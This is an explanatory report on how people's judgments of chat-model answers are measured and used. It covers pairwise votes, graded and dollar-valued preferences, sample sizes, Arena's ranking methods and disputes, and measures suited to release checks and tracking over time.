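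Even with constant noise, votes measure large differences poorly. If 100 people all choose A, its true share of votes is probably at least 97%, but it could be 99% or 99.999%. The difference in value would be 2.5 times as large at 99.999% as at 99%.

Whitfill and Slocum also asked people how much they would pay for the better answer in many pairs, and found that the amounts were more tightly clustered than the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model. This is weak evidence against the model, because the curve describes the noise in one comparison, not how differences in value are spread over thousands of pairs.

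In some settings, vote shares and direct ratings do agree about size. Kattner and Gast (2022), in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, asked 145 people to rate 20 abstract paintings from −10 to 10, choose the better one in all 190 possible pairs, and then rate the paintings again. They fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each painting has a positive weight u, and

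P(A beats B) = u_A / (u_A + u_B).

The average ratings were close to a logarithmic function of these weights, which explained 89% of the variance in the first ratings and 97% in the second. A second experiment with 20 faces gave 93% and 98%. The Bradley–Terry model didn't fit the pooled votes on faces, so the weights for faces came from an extended model that accounted for each face's gender.

Kattner and Gast conclude that equal steps on the rating scale don't stand for equal amounts of liking. This conclusion depends on treating u as the amount of liking. The votes fit equally well if liking is instead measured by the logarithm of u, the Bradley–Terry strength β, and the ratings rise in a nearly straight line with β. The most and least liked paintings were 6.5 rating points apart, and their values of u differed by a factor of 16.6, or about 490 points on the Elo-style scale. One rating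 point corresponded to about 75 Elo-style points on average.

Equal noise is a plausible assumption for these paintings, because they were all of one kind and the choice had no consequences. Requests to a chatbot vary much more in how much the answer matters. The close fit also describes averages over many people, not any one person's judgments.

### Grading the difference in words

Marketing researchers have long asked people to choose between two products and say how strong the preference is. Huber and Holbrook (1982), in *Estimating Temporal Trends in Preferences Measured by Graded Paired Comparisons*, describe several versions. People can mark a point on a scale from "small" to "great", divide 100 chips between the two products, or name the price gap that would make them indifferent between the two. Researchers called this last version "dollarmetric". In each case, the analysis assumes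 that

grade = value of A − value of B + effect of order + error.

Huber and Holbrook had 32 people each spend about four hours comparing jazz recordings in this way. Differences in how much people liked the recordings explained roughly 45% of the variation in their grades, and the order of the recordings explained 2–4%. A listener's grades were therefore fairly consistent with a single value for each recording, but much of the variation remained unexplained.

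The most useful test with chat answers had the same annotators score two answers and say how much better one was than the other. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from Nvidia, annotators first scored each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose one as "slightly better", "better" or "much better", or said that neither was valid, but they couldn't choose a tie. The final dataset has 7,118 pairs.

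The grades mostly repeated the information in the scores. Their correlation with the difference in helpfulness scores was 0.90, although this may be partly because annotators wanted to be consistent with the scores they had just given. The grades added most when the scores were equal. In 45.5% of those pairs, the annotators' combined grades still favoured one answer.

Annotators agreed only moderately on the grades, with a weighted kappa of .49. Wang and colleagues raised this to .88 by keeping the three most similar grades for each pair and removing pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. These steps select for agreement, so the .88 describes the cleaned dataset and not how well people agree when they grade.

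The researchers then trained reward models on the two kinds of data. Some learned to predict the helpfulness score of a single answer. Others used the Bradley–Terry formula to predict which of two answers people preferred, either ignoring the grades or counting a "much better" three times as heavily as a "slightly better". The table shows the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that test whether a reward model picks the better of two answers.

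| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Scores | 93.0 |
| Choices, grades ignored | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by grade | 92.7 |
| Scores, then choices with grades ignored | 92.7 |
| Scores, then choices weighted by grade | 93.7 |

Scores and graded choices were about equally useful, and using both raised the RewardBench result by 0.7 points over scores alone. The result rose to 94.1 when the researchers extrapolated, pushing the model further in the direction that the second stage of training had moved it. Adding choices without their grades didn't help, so the grades seem to carry some extra information. These differences are small enough that chance may have played a part. RewardBench checks only which answer a model scores higher, so a good result doesn't show that the grades correctly measure how much better one answer is.

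Counting "much better" as three times "slightly better" is a guess. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replace it with boundaries between the grades that a computer learns from the data. If the grades run from "A is much worse" to "A is much better", then

P(grade k or lower) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t_k − (value of A − value of B)))),

where t_k is the boundary above grade k. If the boundary above "slightly better" is 1 and the boundary above "better" is 4, for example, the "better" grade covers a range of differences three units wide.

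They trained three small open models on two Nvidia datasets, including the one with matched scores, and evaluated them on two tests. The best version of their method beat all three methods with hand-picked numbers in 7 of 12 comparisons, a modest advantage. Its advantage was much larger in predicting the grades themselves. On 448 new pairs, it came within one level of the right grade 72.5% of the time. The best of the older methods did so 48.7% of the time, after the researchers had fitted boundaries to its output.

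Afsharrad and colleagues also altered training labels by one level. Even when they altered every label, the results on RewardBench barely changed. The learned boundaries can adjust for a consistent shift, such as annotators saying "much better" too easily. The result also suggests that RewardBench is not sensitive to the exact strength of preferences.

Learning the boundaries between grades doesn't make grades comparable between requests. The formula measures differences in units of noise and, like the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the noise is the same everywhere. People may also use different standards for different kinds of pairs, as they may when they rate single answers. Grades do seem to separate firm preferences from weak ones, since users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated a "much better" more often than a "slightly better". But people can firmly prefer one answer over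 another for an unimportant reason.

### Asking for an amount of money

Whitfill and Slocum propose using money as a scale that works for every request. Their labelers ranked the better answer first and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one.

Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave over 25,000 such judgments on pairs from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that naming an amount took about 6–10% longer per pair than just choosing the better answer. Some of these judgments are in money. For others, the researchers gave one reference improvement a value of 1 and asked labelers to value other improvements relative to it.

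The amounts can distinguish large differences in quality from small ones. One labeler preferred a proper list of common data structures by 6.34 to an answer that consisted only of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. Another pair got 0.13 because both answers explained "nuclear family" correctly and one was just more formal and informative.

To train on these amounts, a computer looks for values r that make

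(r(better answer) − r(worse answer) − amount)²

as small as possible on average. A pair with a large amount then pulls the model harder than a pair with a small one. The researchers prove that this method finds the developer's preferred model if there is enough data, the amounts are accurate, and an extra dollar is always worth the same. This avoids their impossibility theorem, which covers only methods based on choices.

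They first checked whether the amounts were more than noise. A model trained on amounts predicted new amounts with a mean squared error 55.9% lower than a model trained only on choices, so the amounts must contain some pattern a model can learn. But the comparison favours the first model, because it was trained to minimise this kind of error, while the second was trained only to predict the winner. Correlations between predicted and actual amounts would be a fairer test. The new amounts also came from the same small group of labelers, so the model could have learned their habits, such as naming high amounts for technical questions.

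### The three training experiments

In the first experiment, people compared two models that differed on only three requests. For each request, they chose the better answer and gave an amount for how much better it was. They then said which model they preferred overall. A method using the amounts picked the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for a method using only the choices.

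The two methods picked different models in only 48 cases. The method using amounts was right in 44 of these and the method using choices in 16. Both count as right when the person liked the models equally, which must have happened 12 times because the two counts add up to 60. In the other 36 cases, the method using amounts was right 32 times and the method using choices 4 times.

This is the best evidence that people can say how much better one answer is, because the researchers checked the amounts people gave against their preferences between whole models. But the same person gave both the amounts and the overall preference, so they could have chosen a model by adding up their amounts. The researchers also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after it gave promising results. Choosing a design this way tends to exaggerate its effect.

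The second experiment simulated the user with a reward model trained on the money dataset and treated its scores as the true values of the answers. A language model trained on the exact differences in score gained 50% more in average value than one trained only on which answer scored higher. It also reached a higher average value after 2,000 training steps than the other did after more than 14,000. This shows how useful it would be to know exactly how much better one answer is, but the amounts real people give are much noisier.

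In the third experiment, the researchers trained language models on the real amounts and choices. They then tested how often each model favoured the answer people had preferred in new pairs, counting all pairs equally or weighting some more heavily than others. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference between answers was and whether it concerned substance or style.

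| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by Claude's view of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Winrate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. Training on amounts made almost no difference when all pairs counted equally, but it helped with larger differences. It raised accuracy on substance by 2.4 points and lowered it on style by 11 points. However, both models were close to the 50% expected from guessing on most of these tests, and both were below 50% on substance.

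Whitfill and Slocum describe the Arena-Hard result as a gain of almost 55%, but both models nearly always lost, and their winrates differed by only 2.1 percentage points.

The results also depended heavily on a training setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With all pairs counted equally, the model trained on amounts favoured the preferred answer 34%, 52% or 65% of the time under three values of this setting. It did at least as well as the model trained on choices each time, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. The two models scored within half a point of each other on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

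### Stated amounts and real payments

Nobody in this study paid for an answer. Economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay "hypothetical bias." Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 review by Murphy and colleagues as evidence that this gap is usually not large.

A constant bias wouldn't matter much, because if a labeler overstates every amount by half, the differences between answers stay in proportion and the ranking of models doesn't change. A bias that varies between requests is more serious. For example, a labeler might name a high amount for a medical correction because it sounds important, even though as a user she would have checked the advice with a doctor anyway.

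To combine the labelers' amounts, the researchers divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, so that a labeler who thinks in cents counts as much as one who thinks in tens of dollars. Like rescaling ratings, this erases any real difference in how much the labelers care. It could also shrink the amounts of a labeler who happened to get more of the important requests, because each pair in the training data went to only one person.

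Dollar amounts also worked badly for the mock jurors, whose awards varied enormously because they had no shared reference point. There are reasons to expect them to work better when a labeler compares two answers she can see. Each labeler priced thousands of pairs, so the researchers could estimate how large her numbers tended to be and correct for it. Each juror saw only ten cases, and the simulated verdicts used the dollar figures without correction. A labeler can also see exactly what the money would buy, and she can start from zero, because an equally good answer is worth nothing extra.

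Even with these advantages, the labeler has to decide whether correcting a date is worth ten cents or a dollar, and her first few amounts may set the level for the rest. Comparing each improvement with the reference improvement that some labelers used could help. Seeing the answers together may also make her overestimate a difference she would not have noticed in ordinary use.

Whitfill and Slocum checked for consistency by having several people price the same small set of pairs, and report that labelers agreed about 67% of the time. This is close to the usual rate when people simply choose between two chat answers, so the figure may reflect agreement on which answer was better rather than on the amounts.

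### Bids for chat models in 2026

Two studies from 2026 asked people to bid for access to a chat model using the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. In this method, a person states the most she would pay, and a computer then draws a random price. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys at that price. Her bid decides whether she buys but not what she pays, so she has no reason to misstate the most she would pay. This works only if the purchase is real, and neither study used real purchases.

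*Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026) found almost no relation between how people rated a model's answers and how much they bid for it. In the study, 117 people rated answers from four models, picked one model, and bid up to $15 for access to it. The average bid was $6.70, with a standard deviation of $4.21, and 12.8% of people bid nothing. People who rated their model's style one point higher on a seven-point scale bid about 50 cents more, but the standard error was 65 cents, so this could easily be chance. Ratings of how clear, concise and appropriate the answers were didn't predict bids either.

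Each person in that analysis made one bid, so the analysis compares different people, who vary in how strictly they rate and how much money they have. A lenient rater with little money, for example, may give a model a high rating but a low bid. These differences could hide a real link between how much a person likes a model and what she would pay for it.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, compared several bids from the same person. In it, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models at once. They chose the best opening answer, and after longer conversations they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. The table shows how far three of the models were ahead of the fourth, an ordinary Llama model.

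| Model | First choice (log-odds) | Rating | Weekly bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on each user's past ratings | +0.38 | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's past ratings | +0.27 | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Given a description of the user | −0.22 | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Choices, ratings and bids put the models in the same order and give similar relative sizes for their leads. The second model's lead is 71% of the first model's by choices, 75% by ratings and 77% by bids. Kattner and Gast found this kind of agreement for paintings, and here it extends to money. Individual judgments were less consistent. People gave their highest rating and their highest bid to the same model in 72.3% of conversations.

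The study doesn't replicate Whitfill and Slocum, because people bid for whole models after short conversations rather than for a better answer to a particular request. They also gave their ratings and bids in the same session, so one may have influenced the other. The results don't show whether people would pay more for an important correction than for a trivial one when both win nearly every vote.

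Economists can check whether stated amounts make sense even when no true value is available. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) applies such checks to language models that advise a person on whether to vote for a tax to protect a watershed. Support should fall as the tax rises, and the stated value should not fall when the plan delivers more. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the first check, voting yes all 600 times, even at $3,000 a year for someone earning $75,000. Claude Sonnet 5's support fell to zero at that price.

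A developer could run similar checks on labelers who put dollar values on chat answers. A labeler should offer at least as much for an answer that corrects a wrong dose and a wrong date as for one that corrects only the dose. If she offers the same few dollars for a corrected dose as for a corrected comma, her amounts don't measure importance, even if she states them consistently.

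## Which measure suits which decision about a chat model?

Developers mostly use people's judgments to choose between two versions of a model, rank many models, check that a model is good enough to release, or track its quality over time. A winrate suits choosing and ranking, but it depends on the opposing model and can't show whether both answers are bad. An average rating can show whether answers are bad, but it drifts over time and stops rising once most users give the top score.

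### Choosing between two versions

Suppose a developer has one person judge both versions' answers to each request, and wants to know how many requests the test needs. Assume that the value of each version's answers varies normally with a variance of 1, independently of the other's, and that the new version is better by a small amount δ on average. The difference in value then has a mean of δ and a variance of 2, so the new version's winrate is

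W = Φ(δ/√2) ≈ ½ + δ/(2√π),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. The number of pairs needed to detect a lead is a constant C times the variance of one observation, divided by the square of the lead. A vote near 50% has a variance of about ¼, so votes need

C × ¼ / (δ/(2√π))² = C × π/δ² pairs.

If the person scores both answers instead, and each score adds noise with variance τ², the difference between the scores has a mean of δ and a variance of 2(1 + τ²). Scores therefore need

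C × 2(1 + τ²)/δ² pairs.

Scores need fewer pairs than votes only if 2(1 + τ²) is less than π, or τ² is below about 0.57. The constant C is the same for both, and is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85, for a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real lead. The table shows the result for δ = 0.1, which corresponds to a winrate of 52.8%.

| Judgment | Noise in each score (τ²) | Pairs needed |
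|---|---|---|
| Votes | – | 2,470 |
| Scores | 0 | 1,570 |
| Scores | 0.25 | 1,960 |
| Scores | 0.57 | 2,470 |
| Scores | 1 | 3,140 |

Precise scores need fewer pairs of answers than pairwise choices do because they also record the size of each difference. The two methods would need the same number of pairs if a person's repeated scores for the same answers had a correlation of 1/(1 + 0.57), or about .64. In Burton and colleagues' study, repeated ratings of faces had correlations of .53 and .63, both below that.

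This calculation favors votes because it assumes that people always pick the answer worth more to them. Suppose instead a person scores both answers in her head, with the same noise, and votes for the higher one. Votes then need C × π(1 + τ²)/δ² pairs, which is 57% more than scores need, however large the noise is. Votes save work only if choosing is much less noisy than scoring, or if rounding and crowding at the top of the rating scale hide differences. Since students agreed about equally well in both formats when they judged chat answers, a developer shouldn't assume that votes need fewer people.

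Small leads take a lot of data to detect in either format. Detecting a 52% winrate with 80% power takes about 4,900 untied votes. If 35% of comparisons end in ties, the developer has to collect about 7,500 votes in total.

| True winrate, without ties | Untied votes needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 785 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

A 52% winrate is a lead of only 14 Elo-style points, and detecting it takes 4,900 votes. If the new version costs more to run, such a small lead may not be worth paying for.

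### Judging replies or whole conversations

The developer of a chatbot that holds long conversations also has to decide whether people should judge each reply or the whole conversation. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five evaluation formats by testing BlenderBot 3B, a Facebook chatbot, against three similar models: one that could give shorter replies, a much smaller one, and one without fine-tuning on conversations.

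In one format, a worker chatted with two models at once and chose between their replies at every turn, and the conversation continued with the chosen reply. In another, workers read two finished conversations and chose the better speaker. A variant used conversations in which each model talked to itself. In the two remaining formats, a worker chatted with one model, marked each reply as good or not, and gave a score from 1 to 5 at the end.

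The table shows BlenderBot 3B's winrate on the question of which model people would prefer to talk to. For the single-model formats, the winrate is how often BlenderBot's score was higher in random samples of the ratings.

| Opponent | Pairs, each reply | Pairs, whole conversation | One model, each reply | One model, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
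| Smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No fine-tuning | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No format was best for every comparison. Comparing whole conversations in pairs showed the largest gap when the models differed in reply length, probably because the difference is obvious side by side. Choosing between replies during a conversation was best at distinguishing the model without fine-tuning, whose replies often made little sense in context. A worker in the middle of a conversation notices this more easily than someone reading a transcript. A single score at the end of the conversation was slightly better than the other formats at separating the large model from the small one.

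Smith and colleagues treat a format as more sensitive if it gives a higher winrate to the model they expected to be better. A format can be more sensitive in this sense without being more valid. If people prefer longer replies only because they see both lengths at once, the more sensitive format is also more misleading.

Winrates also depend on how votes are combined. The reply-by-reply figures in the table exclude the first turn and count each conversation as a win for the model that won more of the remaining turns. Counting every vote equally would lower BlenderBot's winrates from 93% to 80% and from 74% to 63%. A developer therefore can't compare a winrate per reply with a winrate per conversation.

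Scores at the end of a conversation also depended more on the last few replies than on the early ones, and they varied more than the other measures when the researchers split the data into equal blocks of working time. These chatbots are primitive by current standards, and three comparisons are too few to support a general rule. Still, a developer could reasonably use votes on replies to find nonsense and judgments of whole conversations to find repetition or contradictions.

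### What the formats cost

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared four ways of collecting numerical results, along with interviews and written comments. Twenty people, five per method, judged eight texts by four models. They then estimated how many people each method would need to tell the models apart, and calculated its cost by multiplying that number by the time per person and a wage of €12 an hour.

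| Method | Minutes per person | People needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scores | 26 | 32 | €169 |
| Best-worst choices | 38 | 285 | €2,179 |
| Yes-or-no judgments | 33 | 382 | €2,492 |
| Pairwise choices | 61 | 299 | €3,673 |

Pairwise choices appear to need about 22 times as much total participant time as direct scores, but each participant took only 2.3 times as long. The rest of the gap comes from the estimated number of people needed, which is very uncertain with five participants per method. Pairwise choices also took long because each person compared all 28 possible pairs on every criterion, which several participants found tiring and a developer would rarely require.

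GPT-4 came first with all four methods, but second place went to Luminous Base, a German model, with pairwise choices and to Llama 2 with the other three. All the texts answered the same question about listening tests, so the study is weak evidence of which model is better in general. It does suggest that any reasonable method will identify a clear winner, and that the ranking of closely matched models depends more on the method.

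### Ranking many models: how Arena works

Pairwise votes are convenient for ranking many models because each voter compares only two answers and a Bradley–Terry fit combines the votes into one ranking. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor can pick a winner, call a tie or press "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking.

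Since March 2026, Arena has also collected votes during ordinary chats by turning 10% of chats with a single model into comparisons between two random models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that these votes have counted since May. They involve longer and harder requests than other votes. Arena discards comparisons that users skip, so every remaining vote has a winner. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier answers in the chat. The Bradley–Terry fit now includes a term for each bias.

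Before fitting the scores, Arena removes many repeated requests, requests that try to make a model reveal its name, and votes from people with abnormal voting patterns. When Arena strengthened its filter for repeated requests in July 2025, that filter alone removed about 10% of votes. A public model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

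Arena shows some models more often than others, which can distort a ranking. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry scores were accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system from e-sports, gave more consistent results when the numbers were uneven. Arena has kept the Bradley–Terry model but gives more weight to votes on rarely compared models, which widens the margins of error.

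A model's position on the leaderboard can look more certain than it is, so Arena also publishes a rank spread, which runs from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose entire margin of error lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose margins reach above the bottom of its own. For example, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which presents the site's open-source ranking code, lists ten models from an older set of votes. Grok 4 came third with a score of 1093 and a margin from 1078 to 1108, but its true rank among the ten could be anywhere from second to eighth.

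### Separating style from substance

Arena can also adjust its scores for the style of the answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z measures a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ measures how much voters respond to it. Li and colleagues used length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length,

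z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens give a z of 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. If γ is 1 for length, an answer twice as long as its rival gains 0.33 in log-odds, or about 58 Elo-style points, which the fit attributes to length rather than to the model.

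Length had by far the largest effect of the four. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Adjusting for length can also penalize useful content. A model that explains its reasoning step by step writes longer answers, and the explanation may be what the user needed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they observed votes without experimentally changing the length of answers, so they can't fully separate the effect of length from that of content. The unadjusted score suits a developer who wants to know which model people choose, but one who suspects that a model is winning through padding should also look at the adjusted score.

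### How easily can votes change the ranking?

A few votes can decide first place when the top models are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the second-place version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

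Upsets matter so much because a vote affects a Bradley–Terry score more when the result is less expected. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss differs from the prediction by 0.95, compared with 0.5 in an even contest. A single careless vote for a weak model can therefore lower a strong model's score more than a loss to a close rival would.

Huang and colleagues deliberately picked the most influential votes, and the two versions of GPT-4 had nearly equal scores, so the result doesn't mean that two votes could overturn every ranking. On MT-Bench, where experts compared six models, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues credit the experts and the carefully designed questions, but larger gaps between the models could also explain it. In a basketball ranking, removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the leader, so open voting can't be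 the only cause of fragile rankings.

Careless and hostile voters can also distort rankings. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal replaced 10% of the votes in an Arena dataset with random ones, and two of the three models they followed moved five places. When 10% of the votes were deliberately cast in a model's favour, all three rose by at least four places. A developer with access to its own model can usually recognise its answers even when the names are hidden, and the researchers' detector recognised at least 91% of them. In October 2024, they also got 100 automated votes past the live site's checks, making them all ties to avoid affecting the scores.

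Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless, and filters can't easily measure it, because a voter who often disagrees with others may be careless or may have different tastes. Four motivated students who judged open-ended questions with clear criteria still agreed poorly, with a kappa of .27 at best.

### The dispute over private testing

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under code names and then decide which one to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million comparisons and identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before it launched Llama 4. If a company publishes only its best result, that score will be too high on average, even if all the variants are equally good, because the top-scoring variant was probably lucky.

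To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because choosing the higher of two noisy scores creates the bias. Arena's stronger argument is that the effect is smaller than Singh and colleagues estimated. Their simulations suggested gains of roughly 50 to 100 points, but these depended on how much they assumed the variants differed. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and noted that the gain shrinks as new votes arrive.

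A rough calculation gives a figure between these estimates. The identical copies had margins of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical variants would then look about 22 points better than it was. That is enough to gain several places among close competitors, but not enough to turn a weak model into a leading one. If the variants really differ, the company can gain more by releasing the one voters like best, and Arena considers helping it do so a useful service.

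Singh and colleagues also objected that large companies got more Arena data, with an estimated 19.2% going to Google and 20.4% to OpenAI. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70% increased its winrate on the ArenaHard test set from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge instead of human votes, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be smaller.

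Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and Arena sells evaluations to companies that build models.

Arena has since adopted some of the proposed changes. It lists retired models publicly, and if it tested a model in secret, it marks the model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. Its 2026 policy still lets companies test several variants, and Arena sends the results of unreleased models only to the company. Arena therefore still hasn't met Singh and colleagues' main demand, that it publish every score.

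### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experimental version gave expressive answers full of emojis, while the version Meta released to the public did not, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the released version ranked 32nd.

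Meta's launch text, quoted by Willison (2025), advertised the score and labelled the variant "experimental". Arena replied, in a statement Willison also reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". The fall of 30 places overstates the difference in quality because, as The Decoder notes, scores on the leaderboard are often very close. But anyone who chose the public model because of the ranking was relying on votes for a different model.

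### Which faults come from pairwise voting?

Some of these problems would remain even if Arena verified every voter. Scale AI's leaderboard accepts votes only from verified users, limits each to one account and doesn't share the votes with outsiders, but length still had a strong effect. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Pairwise voting also makes scores depend on the opponents, lets an answer's position influence the vote, and counts a trivial win as much as an important one.

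Star ratings wouldn't prevent hostile votes, secret variants, unequal access to data or unannounced removals, which come from running an open platform. A company could still test 27 variants and publish the highest average rating, and a hostile voter could give every rival one star. Voter checks and publication rules address these problems, but even with them, a winrate still wouldn't measure how much better one answer is than another.

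The Llama 4 case had both kinds of fault. Voters liked a style they might not want every day, and the rules let a company advertise a score for a model the public couldn't use.

### Checking that a model is good enough

A model can win most of its comparisons and still be too poor to release. In Smith and colleagues' study, BlenderBot 3B won 84–85% of conversations against two of its rivals for more interesting replies, but when workers judged it alone, they marked only 44% of its replies as interesting.

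A "both are bad" button could reveal this, but only if the site reports those votes separately. Scale AI's formula counts such a vote as a tie, as did the early Arena code quoted in *Human level representation*, an online discussion of the leaderboard. A participant suggested counting it as a win for human intelligence over both models. A more practical version is to use an acceptable human answer as the opponent, as OpenAI did in GDPval, because a winrate against a known standard shows more about quality than one against another model.

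The simplest check is to describe an acceptable answer and measure the share of answers that meet the description. A description such as "A customer could act on this without correcting it" is easier to apply consistently than "4 out of 5". If about 90% of answers are acceptable, roughly 860 independent judgments give a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The share is also more useful here than an average rating, in which excellent answers can make up for unacceptable ones.

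Users can't judge mistakes they don't recognise, so a model that gives medical or legal advice also needs expert reviewers. Rare, dangerous failures need a separate test with requests designed to provoke them.

Developers can also observe what users do. Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026 for models that carry out tasks, counts events such as file downloads, retries and signs of disapproval. These measures can mislead too. Arena's original "steerability" score recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to reward models for getting the task right the first time.

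### Tracking quality over time

A company can collect ratings every day to track a model's average, but a change in that average may come from the raters rather than the model. Smith and colleagues found that scores for single models depended strongly on the day they were collected, probably because different workers took part, so they had to test all four models at the same time to compare them fairly. A company's users also change, and their standards may change too.

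One remedy is to mix the same old answers into every batch, without telling the raters which they are. Suppose the average rating of new answers rises from 3.9 to 4.1 between March and June, and the average for the old answers rises from 3.60 to 3.75. The raters have probably become more lenient by 0.15 points, so only 0.05 of the rise is likely to reflect better answers. This correction fails if most answers get the top score.

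A developer can also save an old version's answers and have people compare them with new ones, which cancels out changes in raters' leniency. But once the current model wins 98% of comparisons, further improvements barely change the winrate, so the developer needs to add answers from stronger models over time.

Comparing each version only with the one before it avoids this problem but can exaggerate progress. If ten new versions in a row each win 55% of comparisons with their predecessor, the Bradley–Terry model places the last version about 350 Elo-style points above the original and predicts that it wins 88% of comparisons between the two. The real winrate may be lower, especially if each version won by exploiting a weakness of the one before. An occasional direct comparison with the original would test the prediction.

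Public leaderboard scores are poorly suited to tracking a single model over time because the opponents, the voters' requests and the method all change. When Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats in May 2026, it warned that scores could shift slightly as it added votes from earlier months. A developer who wants a long record should keep the raw votes and recalculate old scores whenever the method changes.

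### Measures for common decisions

| Decision | Suitable measure | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two similar versions | Winrate or difference in scores, with the same person judging both answers | A small lead needs thousands of judgments; a winrate ignores rare, costly failures |
| Choose a model when a few requests matter most | Separate tests of those requests, with judgments of how much better each answer is | People may state the size of a difference inconsistently |
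| Choose a model for long conversations | Votes on replies together with judgments of whole conversations | Side-by-side viewing exaggerates length; final scores favour recent replies |
| Rank many models | Bradley–Terry scores with margins of error, with and without style adjustment | Close models swap places; companies may publish only their best variant |
| Check that a model is good enough | Share of answers that meet a described standard, with expert review of serious errors | Lenient raters; failures too rare to appear in the sample |
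| Track quality over time | Comparisons with saved answers, or ratings with the same old answers in every batch | Old opponents become too easy; users and their requests change |
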